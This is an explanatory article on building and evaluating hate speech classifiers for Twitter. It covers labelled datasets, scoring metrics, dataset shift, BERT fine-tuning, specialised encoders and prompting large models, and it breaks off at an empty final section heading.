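# Hate speech detection on Twitter with transfer learning: accuracy gains and dataset shift

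## Hateful tweets, labelled datasets and how classifiers are scored

Hate speech detection is the task of deciding by computer whether a text attacks a person or group because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Much of the research uses posts from Twitter, renamed X in 2023. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text in *Web(er) of Hate*, and 70 of them drew on Twitter. The program that decides whether a tweet is hateful is called a classifier. It takes in the tweet and outputs either a label ("hate" or "not hate") or a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score becomes a label once someone picks a threshold above which a post counts as hate.

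Researchers build a hate speech classifier by collecting tweets, having people label them, and fitting the classifier to the labelled examples. They now usually start with a language model already trained on a large amount of general text (pretraining) and continue training it on a few thousand labelled tweets (fine-tuning). Reusing what a model learned elsewhere is called transfer learning. In a within-dataset test, researchers hold back some of the labelled tweets and compare the classifier's answers with the human labels. In a cross-dataset test, they train on one collection and test on another. Classifiers tend to score well within a dataset and a good deal worse across datasets. Explaining this gap requires knowing what the tweets are and who labelled them.

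### Hate, offence and everything else

Three invented tweets illustrate the difference between hate speech and offensive language. "Immigrants are all thieves, keep them away from our kids" is hate speech, because it condemns people for belonging to a group. "That referee is a complete bloody idiot" is offensive language, because it insults a man for his refereeing and not for his race, religion or sex. "Two missed penalties and now it's raining" is neither.

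Real tweets are harder to classify, mainly because rude words are often a poor guide to whether a tweet is hateful. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. This definition deliberately excluded much coarse language, such as slurs that some speakers use among themselves and quoted song lyrics. The paper's classifier made errors in both directions. It labelled a tweet praising an openly gay actor as hateful or offensive, apparently because of the words "gay" and "queer". It also labelled as harmless a tweet denying that anyone but Anglo-Saxon Protestants has a right to live in the United States, since the tweet contained no slur.

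Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, criticised most earlier work for treating hate and offensive language as one category, and there is no universal definition to separate them. Ordinary annotators also struggle with fine distinctions. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, began with seven labels: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. They took 88 tweets that an earlier round had marked as inappropriate and showed each to between 10 and 20 paid workers, who mostly disagreed about which inappropriate label applied. The team dropped cyberbullying, which hardly anyone chose, and merged offensive and aggressive into abusive. They kept hateful as a separate label because its votes did not correlate significantly with those for any other label.

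### Why researchers search for hate instead of sampling it

Hateful tweets are rare, so labelling a random sample is an inefficient way to build a dataset. Founta and colleagues put abusive tweets at between 0.1 and 3 per cent of the total, depending on the label, and *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) cites a common assumption of about 1 per cent for hate speech on social media. At 1 per cent, finding 1,000 hateful tweets means labelling about 100,000. If five people judge each tweet, that takes half a million judgments, nearly all of them on harmless posts.

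So researchers search specifically for hateful tweets. Wang and colleagues counted 73 datasets collected by keyword or hashtag, 26 collected from posts sent to pages or accounts likely to attract hate, and 25 collected from particular users' posts. Many datasets combined these methods. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, searched for 17 terms, among them "feminazi", "islam terrorism" and "MKR", the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants drew many sexist comments. Even targeted searches return mostly tweets that aren't hate speech. Only 5 per cent of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues found with a lexicon of hate terms were hate speech, partly because the lexicon included words like "charlie" and "bird". The organisers of HatEval, a 2019 research competition described in *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019), got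 about 10 per cent using a mixture of keywords and targeted accounts.

The choice of search terms shapes the data the classifier sees. Hateful tweets that contain none of the terms are left out unless another method catches them. Words that merely appear alongside the terms can also become associated with hate. In Waseem and Hovy's collection, "#mkr" and "kat", a name from tweets about a cooking show, are among the ten most common words in sexist tweets, and fragments of "kat" were among the strongest signs of sexism for their classifier. That inference is sound within the collection but useless elsewhere.

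Founta and colleagues took 70,000 tweets at random from Twitter's public stream and boosted the sample with 10,000 that a sentiment program rated strongly negative and that contained at least one offensive word. Abusive and hateful labels made up almost half of the annotations in an equal mix of random and boosted tweets, and about 4 per cent in the random part.

### Five datasets

Five datasets come up often in research on English-language tweets. Percentages are shares of each dataset, except for Founta and colleagues, where they are shares of individual judgments.

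| Dataset | Size | How its makers collected it | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 tweets | Search for 17 terms, over two months | Racist 12%, sexist 20%, neither 68% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,802 tweets | Lexicon search to find users, then a sample of those users' tweets containing lexicon terms | Hate 5%, offensive 76%, neither 17% |
| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 tweets | Seven-eighths random, one-eighth boosted | Abusive 11%, hateful 7.5%, normal 59%, spam 22.5% |
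| HatEval (Basile and colleagues) | 19,600 tweets: 13,000 English, 6,600 Spanish | Accounts of likely victims, histories of known haters, keywords | Hateful 42%, not hateful 58% |
| HateXplain (Mathew and colleagues) | 20,148 posts: 9,055 from Twitter, 11,093 from Gab | Lexicon search | Hate 29%, offensive 27%, normal 39%, no majority 5% |

The teams labelled their data in different ways. Waseem and Hovy labelled their tweets themselves and had an outside annotator review the labels. Their eleven criteria go well beyond slurs and include criticising a minority without a well-founded argument and defending xenophobia. The other four teams paid crowdworkers. Davidson et al. and Mathew et al. used the majority label from three or more people per post, and Founta et al. used the majority label from five. For HatEval, which covers only hate against immigrants and women, Basile et al. counted the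 crowd's label as one vote and added votes from two experts, so the experts could overrule the crowd if they agreed.

The datasets also differed in how much their annotators agreed. Waseem and Hovy report a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Mathew and colleagues report 0.46 for HateXplain on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and regard that as high for the field. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from a reviewer checking finished labels and the second from strangers labelling independently. Still, an alpha of 0.46 means that many of the labels treated as correct in HateXplain were decided by narrow votes.

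The shares in the last column also need careful interpretation. HatEval's is 42 per cent because the organisers deliberately over-represented hateful tweets to give the classifiers a more balanced set. HateXplain's is an average across two platforms. About 8 per cent of its Twitter posts are hateful, against 47 per cent of those from Gab, a smaller social network with little moderation, so nearly nine in ten of its hateful examples are not tweets. The racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset came from just nine accounts.

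Training on one dataset and testing on another requires a label mapping, a rule that converts one set of categories into the other. Antypas and Camacho-Collados, who merged 13 datasets, counted racism and sexism as hate. Where a dataset had a hateful class and also an offensive or abusive one, they counted only the hateful class as hate. Counting "offensive" tweets as hate too would raise the share of hate in Davidson and colleagues' dataset from 5 per cent to 81 per cent.

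Some teams publish only the ID numbers of their tweets, so other researchers have to fetch the tweets from the platform. Antypas and Camacho-Collados had to do this for three of their datasets and found that about 10,000 tweets were gone. Two studies that name the same dataset may therefore have trained on different tweets. Despite these problems, researchers still use the collections, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) uses HateXplain for all its experiments.

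### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 tweets, 50 of them hateful, and a classifier flags 40 tweets as hate. Half of its flags are right. A table that sets human labels against the classifier's answers is a confusion matrix:

| | Classifier: hate | Classifier: not hate |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: hate | 20 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) |
| Annotators: not hate | 20 (false positives) | 930 (true negatives) |

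Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95 per cent. A program that never flags anything would also reach 95 per cent, so the score is less impressive than it sounds.

Precision and recall look at one class at a time. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful, TP / (TP + FP), which here is 20 / 40 = 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful tweets that the classifier catches, TP / (TP + FN), or 20 / 50 = 0.40. F1 is their harmonic mean:

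F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the hate class that gives 40 / 90, or 0.44. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, very low precision) or by flagging only one blatant case (the reverse). The same calculation for the "not hate" class gives 0.97.

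The overall score depends on how the two F1 scores are combined. Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight: (0.44 + 0.97) / 2 ≈ 0.71. Weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the test set: 0.05 × 0.44 + 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.95, calculated before rounding. The program that never flags anything gets a macro-F1 of about 0.49 but a weighted F1 of about 0.93.

| Measure | Classifier above | Program that flags nothing |
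|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F1, hate class | 0.44 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

A classifier can therefore have a weighted F1 above 0.9 without detecting any hate speech. Davidson and colleagues' best model had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on the hate class its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, giving an F1 of about 0.51. Basile and colleagues ranked the HatEval entries by macro-F1 because they wanted a measure that does not depend on class size. Macro-F1 suits this task, even if it may exaggerate a weak result on a rare class, because the rare class is the one the classifier is built to find.

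Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro-F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other takes the harmonic mean of the classes' mean precision and mean recall. On the matrix above they give 0.709 and 0.711, but the gap can reach 0.5 when one class has near-perfect precision and almost no recall and the other has the reverse. Both F1 scores are then close to zero, while mean precision and mean recall are each about 0.5. The two formulas can also rank the same classifiers differently. Here, "macro-F1" always means the average of the class F1 scores.

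All these measures depend on the threshold. Two others measure how well the classifier's scores rank hateful posts above non-hateful ones. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful post above a randomly chosen non-hateful one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. It equals the sum of the precision at each step down the ranking, weighted by the gain in recall, so only steps that reach a new hateful post count.

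*Metrics and scoring*, part of the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example with four items scored 0.8, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.1. Here the items scored 0.8 and 0.35 stand for hateful posts and the other two for harmless ones. The hateful post scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one hateful and one harmless post, so ROC AUC is 0.75. Going down the ranking, precision is 1 at the first hateful post and 2/3 at the second. Each adds half of the recall, so average precision is the mean of the two values, 0.83.

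If each harmless post is replaced with ten that have the same score, ROC AUC stays at 0.75, because a random hateful post is still as likely to outscore a random harmless one. Average precision falls to 0.58, because ten harmless posts now rank above the second hateful one. A random classifier's average precision equals the base rate, the share of posts that are hateful, so it also falls, from 0.5 to 0.09. Average precision therefore means little without the base rate, and a moderator can't tell from ROC AUC how many of the flagged posts will be mistakes.

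### When the test stops resembling the use

A held-out test predicts later performance only if the training data, the test data and all future posts come from the same distribution. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) spell out this assumption in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* and conclude from a review of cross-dataset studies that it does not hold for existing hate speech datasets.

It helps to write the assumption down. Let x be a post and y its label. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting a particular post with a particular label, and this splits into two factors:

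p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The joint distribution p(x, y) is the product of p(x), the distribution of posts, and p(y | x), the probability that a given post receives a given label. Dataset shift is any difference between p(x, y) in training and in use.

In a text shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the distribution of tweets, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the tweet, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a classifier might be trained on tweets about a cooking show and then used on tweets about an election, with annotators applying the same labelling rule to both.

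In an annotation change, or concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same post would now receive a different label. For example, a platform might decide that demeaning remarks about women count as hate, when its annotators used to label them "offensive".

The joint distribution can also be written as p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y), which makes a base-rate shift easier to see. In such a shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not, so hateful and harmless posts each look the same as before. This happens, for example, when a classifier trained on a dataset with 42 per cent hateful posts is used on a stream where 1 per cent are hateful. Both p(x) and p(y | x) then change, because the mix of posts is different and an ambiguous post is less likely to be hateful, even though the labelling rule is the same.

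The distinction matters in practice because detecting an annotation change requires newly labelled posts. A text shift can often be detected from unlabelled posts, by looking at what people in the new source are talking about.

Usually, though, these changes occur together. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and tests it on Waseem and Hovy's. The topics differ, because Davidson and colleagues searched with a general lexicon of hate terms and Waseem and Hovy with 17 terms they chose themselves. The labels differ, because Davidson and colleagues' annotators tended to treat sexist language as merely offensive, whereas sexism is one of Waseem and Hovy's two hateful categories. The share of hateful tweets also rises from 5 per cent to 32 per cent. If the score drops, the researcher cannot tell from the drop alone how much of it is due to the words, the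 labels or the proportions.

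## How a pretrained language model becomes a hate speech classifier

Many hate speech classifiers build on BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder, which means it takes in a text and returns a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of it. To turn BERT into a classifier, researchers add a small output layer that converts the vectors into a score for each label, then train the whole model on labelled tweets.

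### One tweet, from text to score

The first step is to clean the tweets. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2019), in *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection*, replaced user names, links, numbers and emoticons with placeholder words, split run-together hashtags into ordinary words, removed punctuation and put everything in lower case. If the earlier invented tweet, "Immigrants are all thieves, keep them away from our kids", were addressed to another user and ended with the hashtag "#SendThemHome" and a link, these rules would turn it into "user immigrants are all thieves keep them away from our kids send them home url".

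Cleaning the tweets determines which clues the classifier can use. If a placeholder replaces every user name, the classifier cannot tie hate to particular accounts. This is a risk in Waseem and Hovy's data, where nine accounts wrote all the racist tweets. Bose, Illina and Fohr (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Cross-corpora Abusive Language Detection*, kept frequent user names such as Donald Trump's because they could be informative, so their classifier could learn that a name alone signals abuse. Splitting hashtags also leaves such clues in the text. Bose and colleagues list "#notsexist" among the frequent words in the abusive tweets of Waseem and Hovy's collection, and the classifier can use it just as well when it is split into "not sexist".

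Cleaning can also remove too much. Zagidullina, Patoulidis and Bokstaller (2021), in *Model Bias in NLP Application to Hate Speech Classification*, deleted common function words and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. This would shrink the example to something like "immigrant thief keep away kid", which no longer makes a claim about all immigrants. Mozafari and colleagues kept the function words because BERT works on the sequence of words.

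Next, a tokeniser splits the cleaned text into tokens. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, which are whole words or fragments. The tokeniser breaks any word outside the vocabulary into fragments, so a rare slur or a misspelling still reaches the encoder. It also adds a special marker before the first word and another after the last. The fifteen-word example tweet therefore becomes 17 tokens if all its words are in the vocabulary. Mozafari and colleagues fixed every input at 64 tokens, padding shorter tweets with zeros and cutting longer ones.

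The encoder first represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. This is the sum of three vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position and one that distinguishes the first text from the second when the input is a pair. The token vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each, a mechanism called self-attention recalculates every token's vector as a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, to the left and right. By the last layer, the vector for "thieves" also depends on "immigrants" and "all", so it would differ in a tweet about burglars.

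The simplest classifiers keep only the final vector of the opening marker and treat it as a summary of the tweet. Call it h. The output layer multiplies h by a table of weights W, adds a constant b for each label, and so produces one raw score per label:

z = Wh + b

The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose an untrained output layer gives the example scores of 0.5 for "hate" and 1.5 for "not hate". Then exp(0.5) = 1.65 and exp(1.5) = 4.48, so the probability of hate is 1.65 / (1.65 + 4.48) = 0.27. The example is labeled "hate", so training has to raise this probability.

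### The loss function

Training requires a measure of the classifier's error, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. For the example, it is −ln(0.27) = 1.31. It would be close to 0 if the classifier had given hate a probability near 1.

In a dataset with few hateful tweets, the harmless ones make up most of the total loss, and the classifier can reduce it by calling nearly everything harmless. One remedy is to give each class a weight. Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, use the standard formula:

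L = −Σ_c w_c y_c ln(p_c), with w_c = N / (K × n_c)

Here y_c is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, N is the number of training tweets, K the number of classes and n_c the number of tweets in class c. In a set of 1,000 tweets, 100 of them hateful, a hateful tweet gets the weight 1,000 / (2 × 100) = 5 and a harmless one 1,000 / (2 × 900) = 0.56, so the 100 hateful tweets together carry as much weight as the 900 harmless ones. The weight of 5 raises the loss on the example tweet from 1.31 to 6.57. If the annotators had labelled the same tweet "not hate", the weighted loss would be 0.17.

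The weights also change what the output means. Suppose annotators label a share π of a certain kind of tweet as hate. The output that minimises the weighted loss for that kind of tweet is

p = w₁π / (w₁π + w₀(1 − π))

where w₁ is the weight for hate and w₀ the weight for harmless tweets. With the weights above, a kind of tweet that is hateful one time in ten gets p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags tweets that are far more likely to be harmless than hateful. The class shares of the training set have entered the score, and they stay there when the classifier moves to a stream with different shares.

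Class weighting may also help less than its popularity suggests. Ren and colleagues trained BERT on 11,882 tweets, a third of them offensive, with and without class weights. Macro-F1 on held-out tweets was 0.774 with weights and 0.768 without. The standard deviation across the three unweighted runs was 0.013, about twice the gain. Their results were equally inconclusive on a subtask where one class outnumbered the other by 7.5 to 1.

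### What pretraining supplies and fine-tuning changes

Before BERT trains on labelled tweets, it trains on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Its main task in this stage is to predict 15 per cent of the tokens, picked at random, from the words on both sides. A good prediction for "The police caught the ___ with the stolen car" requires some knowledge of grammar, word meaning and the topic. This stage needs no human labels because the hidden word is the answer.

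The program usually replaces a chosen token with a special blank marker, but 10 per cent of the time it substitutes a random token, and another 10 per cent of the time it leaves the token unchanged. Devlin and colleagues did this to reduce the mismatch between pretraining and later use, when the blank marker never appears. BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Pretraining used the opening marker's vector only for this second task, so the vector is not a useful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned.

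Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters. After each small batch of labelled tweets, an algorithm calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts each one in the direction that lowers the loss. These updates change the output layer and all twelve encoder layers. For the example tweet, they raise the hate score and alter how the encoder represents "immigrants" next to "thieves".

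A few thousand labelled tweets can be enough to train the classifier because most of its parameters are already pretrained. The standard version of BERT has 110 million parameters, and an output layer for two labels adds only 1,538 (2 × 768 weights and two constants). The model has already learned English in pretraining, so it only has to learn the boundary between the labels from the tweets.

Results on other language tasks fit this explanation. Devlin and colleagues compared BERT with an OpenAI model of the same size that used only the words to the left of each token. BERT's accuracy was 2.5 points higher on a task with 392,000 labelled examples and about 10 points higher on a similar task with 2,500. This suggests that better pretraining matters most when there are few labelled examples.

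The loss measures only how well the model's predictions match the labels, so the model can reduce it by using any feature that predicts them. In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, such features can include the hashtag "#mkr" as well as demeaning remarks.

Small training sets also make results unstable. In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained output layers on five copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their pretraining text. They also varied the output layer's random starting values. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, macro-F1 ranged from 0.675 to 0.731 depending on these random choices, so a three-point gain from a new design in a single run may be entirely due to chance.

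Masud and colleagues also tested how the amount of pretraining affects hate speech detection, using 84 snapshots saved during the pretraining of RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's architecture. Performance peaked at about the second snapshot and then fell. They suggest that a model that has not fully learned standard English may work better on noisy posts. However, they trained only the output layer on top of each snapshot, so the finding may not hold when fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder.

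### A training recipe from 2026

Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, fine-tuned BERT separately on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, HatEval and HateXplain. Their settings were:

- a learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, of 2 × 10⁻⁵, rising from zero over the first tenth of training and then falling steadily
- batches of 64 posts
- three epochs, meaning three passes through the training data
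- inputs of up to 512 tokens
- class-weighted cross-entropy

Fine-tuning on HatEval used 2,000 training tweets, or about 32 batches per epoch. Turning the language model into a hate speech classifier took roughly 96 weight updates over three epochs.

The researchers' label mapping affects the classifier through both the labels and the class weights in the loss. About 41 per cent of the HatEval tweets in their test set are hateful, and at that share the standard formula gives weights of about 1.2 for hate and 0.85 for the rest. For Davidson and colleagues' data, the researchers counted a tweet as hate if most annotators chose "hate", or if most chose "offensive" and at least one chose "hate", and they dropped the other offensive tweets. This raised the share of hate from 5 per cent to 53 per cent, which makes both weights roughly 1. If they had kept every tweet and counted only the majority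 "hate" label, the weights would have been about 10 and 0.53.

*Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) and *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026), the DistilBERT study in the table, use similar settings.

| Study | Encoder | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozafari and colleagues | BERT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 32 |
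| Shubeli and colleagues | BERT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 64 |
| Ren and colleagues | BERT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the encoder, 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the output layer | Until validation macro-F1 stops improving | 16 |
| *Aligning Implied Statements* | BERT and HateBERT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 8 |
| DistilBERT study | DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 16 |

The shared learning rate is one of four that Devlin and colleagues tried in 2018, and they also trained for three epochs. The number of epochs varies most: the DistilBERT study found 30 epochs best on its own data, while one of the models that Ren and colleagues trained performed best on held-out tweets at around the fourth epoch and then got worse, although its training loss kept falling. With each further epoch, the model can fit the quirks of the same few thousand tweets more closely. Held-out tweets from the same collection share many of those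 quirks, so testing on them may not reveal the overfitting.

### Output layers and frozen layers

The simplest output layer uses one vector and discards the rest. Mozafari and colleagues tested whether more elaborate designs do better by putting four different classifiers on top of BERT:

1. A single layer applied to the opening marker's final vector, as in the example above.
2. The same vector passed through two extra hidden layers of 768 units each before the softmax.
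3. A bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes the final vectors of all the tokens one after another in both directions while updating an internal memory. Its last state goes to the softmax.
4. A convolutional network over the output of all twelve encoder layers. A filter slides along the tweet three tokens at a time, the network keeps the strongest response from each encoder layer, and those responses together go to the softmax.

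The convolutional design scored best overall, and the design with extra hidden layers did worse than the plain layer on both datasets. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the first result to the lower layers holding more information about syntax and the higher layers more about context. They don't explain the second result, but it may be because two hidden layers of this size add nearly 1.2 million randomly initialised parameters, which is a lot to train on roughly 16,000 to 20,000 tweets.

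Masud and colleagues found the opposite when they froze the encoder, leaving its parameters as pretraining had set them. An output layer with an extra hidden stage then usually beat a single layer. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the best macro-F1 rose from between 0.66 and 0.69 to between 0.73 and 0.76, but it hardly changed on Dynabench, whose posts people wrote specifically for the dataset. The two findings are compatible, because the output layer has to learn more of the task when the encoder cannot adapt.

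More complex output layers can also learn more patterns specific to one dataset. The convolutional filter detects a short phrase wherever it occurs, which helps with slurs but works equally well for a phrase like "not sexist" that happens to be characteristic of one dataset. The LSTM can learn word order, including stock openings. Researchers still add such layers, and the DistilBERT study adds an LSTM and an attention layer.

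Freezing part of the model limits how much of it can absorb those habits, and it reduces the computation needed for training. Zagidullina and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT on 600,000 online comments from a public competition. They then continued training on about 5,600 of Davidson and colleagues' tweets, leaving out those that were offensive but not hateful. They compared three setups: nothing frozen, the initial token vectors frozen, and half of the encoder frozen as well. Precision on hate was 0.92 with nothing frozen and 0.85 in the other two setups, while recall stayed between 0.84 and 0.87. Their test set held only about 140 hateful tweets and they report one run per setup, so the safest reading is that freezing half the encoder reduced performance only slightly.

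On a second dataset, HASOC, which combines posts from Twitter and Facebook, recall stayed below 0.10 whichever layers the researchers froze. They read posts labelled hateful and concluded that many were only political criticism. Freezing layers can't protect a classifier from such labels, because the output layer still learns from them. Freezing also preserves whatever the frozen layers learned earlier, in this case from the competition comments.

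### Encoders for tweets, abuse and other languages

BERT's pretraining text contains few hashtags, abbreviations or insults, so several teams have pretrained models on tweets. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020), in *BERTweet*, kept BERT's architecture and pretrained it from scratch on English tweets, using RoBERTa's training procedure. According to *Not-NUTs at W-NUT 2020 Task 2* (2020), the pretraining text was 845 million tweets from January 2012 to August 2019 and 5 million about COVID-19. Because language on Twitter keeps changing, a fixed model becomes outdated. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, therefore released a series of models that continue pretraining on newer tweets, meant to handle posts written after the training data.

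HateBERT was made by continuing BERT's gap-filling training on about 43 million tokens from Reddit communities that the site had banned for hateful, offensive or abusive content. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) gives that figure and notes that HateBERT outperformed BERT on all the abuse datasets tested. The extra text is little more than 1 per cent of what BERT had already processed, so HateBERT is better understood as BERT with altered word associations than as a new model.

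Masud and colleagues doubt that such specialised encoders are necessary. In their comparison, a general encoder with a more complex output layer could match one pretrained on abusive text. Newer pretraining text did not help consistently either. Versions of RoBERTa trained on text from late 2022 did much better than the 2019 original on only three of seven datasets. Most of the datasets are older than the original model, so newer text had little to add, and the results don't show whether it would help with new posts.

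One of the three gains, 25 points on Founta and colleagues' tweets, was so large that Masud and colleagues suspect the newer models had already processed those tweets in pretraining. BERTweet carries the same risk because its pretraining data cover the months in which Founta and colleagues gathered their tweets, and could include some of their test tweets, though without labels. An encoder can therefore learn from part of a dataset before fine-tuning begins. HateBERT carries a different risk because it was further pretrained on posts from a few banned forums with their own targets and slang.

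For languages with few labelled posts, the usual starting point is a multilingual encoder. Multilingual BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, so it learned Urdu, for example, from encyclopedia articles. Zubair (2025), in *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu*, studied the informal Urdu that people type in the Latin alphabet, which has no standard spelling. The word for "good" may appear as "acha" or "achaa", and "badal" may mean "cloud" or "change". The tokeniser may split each spelling differently, and a small training set will contain only some of them.

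Zubair compared several ways of training with few labels. One of them, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the encoder's large weight tables and trains two small tables whose product is added to each. For a table of 768 by 768 numbers and a rank of 8, this means training about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000. Another, prompt tuning, reuses the gap-filling exercise from pretraining. It adds a template with a blank to the post and takes the label from the word the model fills in. LoRA performed best overall. The class weights were 2.78 for toxic comments and 0.61 for the rest, which corresponds to about 18 per cent toxic comments, so a classifier built this way still depends on the class proportions of one dataset.

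### One representation from several datasets

A model trained on one small dataset learns that dataset's quirks, so another option is to train on several at once. Their labels differ, though, as those of Waseem and Hovy and of Davidson and colleagues do. In *Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Rizoiu, Wang and colleagues (2019) avoided mapping labels between datasets by sharing most of the network and giving each dataset its own output layer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2023) published the final version of the method in *Transfer learning for hate speech detection in social media*.

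The shared part starts with ELMo, an older pretrained model that, like BERT, gives a word different vectors in different sentences. Yuan and colleagues chose it because it needs less computing power than models like BERT, and combined it with word vectors pretrained on two billion tweets. A bidirectional LSTM, trained on the hate speech data, adapts the vectors to the task. The network then reduces each tweet to one vector by taking the largest value in each dimension across its words. Each dataset has its own output layer, trained only on that dataset's labels, but errors from both datasets adjust the shared LSTM.

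Yuan and colleagues trained one network on two datasets, 15,216 tweets labelled by Waseem's scheme and 22,304 by Davidson and colleagues'. The reasoning is that racist, sexist and otherwise hateful tweets share features, and that a network trained on both sets of labels will keep those features and rely less on the peculiarities of either set. They over-sampled the smaller classes, where others weight the loss. When they reduced the Waseem training data and kept all of the Davidson data, the shared network beat the single-dataset version in eight of ten comparisons. With full data the gain was small, which they attribute to differences in how the two datasets were labelled.

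In Yuan and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the tweet vectors, the harmless tweets from both datasets overlapped, as expected if the network had learned features of harmless tweets common to both. The racist and sexist tweets formed tight clusters at the edges, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to how Waseem's data was collected. The shared network still associated words related to Islam with racism, and it misclassified a harmless tweet as racist because it contained such words.

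Sharing one encoder across tasks can also hurt performance. Ren and colleagues compared a single BERT with three output layers to three separate BERTs, one for each of three related labelling tasks on the same tweets. The separate models did better on all three, by 7.1 points of macro-F1 on the task with the most uneven classes and by 1.4 and 0.7 points on the others, but they needed three times as many parameters. Ren and colleagues ran each version only once, and the 7.1-point gap comes from a test set of 240 tweets, so its size is uncertain. Still, a shared encoder has to balance the errors of all its tasks, and it can do worse on the task with the fewest examples of one class.

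### Prompting without training

A large language model can classify tweets without fine-tuning if the researcher gives it an instruction along with each tweet. Shubeli and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to follow instructions. They told the model to act as a hate speech reviewer and reply only with 1 for hate or 0 for not hate, and included two labelled example posts from a corpus outside their test datasets.

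They did not use the reply itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they took the probabilities of "1" and "0" and rescaled them to add up to 1:

q(x) = P(1 | x) / (P(0 | x) + P(1 | x))

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.30 and "0" a probability of 0.10, and spreads the rest over other tokens, the score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Shubeli and colleagues repeated this with ten wordings of the question and averaged the scores. This average can be used to rank tweets or compared with a threshold, like the output of a fine-tuned classifier.

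Prompting does not change a model's parameters, so a prompted classifier cannot learn from a training set that "#mkr" signals sexism. Its definition of hate comes from the wording of the prompt and from what the model learned earlier. The ten wordings differ. One describes hatred or humiliation aimed at a group, another covers only insults about sexual orientation, and two cover any explicit language that might count as "offensive or hateful", which would include the rant about the referee. Averaging combines these into a broad definition that no annotator applied. This may help explain why, in 99 per cent of its confident errors on HateXplain, the model labelled a post hateful when the annotators had not.

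The test posts may also have been in a prompted model's pretraining text. Shubeli and colleagues repeated their experiments with OLMo, a family of models whose pretraining text is public, and found between a third and three-fifths of the benchmark test posts in that text. This overlap makes a high score on an old benchmark weaker evidence of how well a model will classify new posts, though it does not prove that the model memorised the test posts or their labels. Llama 3's pretraining text is not public, so nobody outside Meta can make the same check.

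The other drawback is that Llama-3-8B needs far more computation than BERT. It has about 73 times as many parameters, and the averaging method runs it ten times per tweet. Shubeli and colleagues therefore used it mainly to label training tweets for BERT, so that BERT could do the day-to-day classification.

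## Reported accuracy gains and the errors that inflate them

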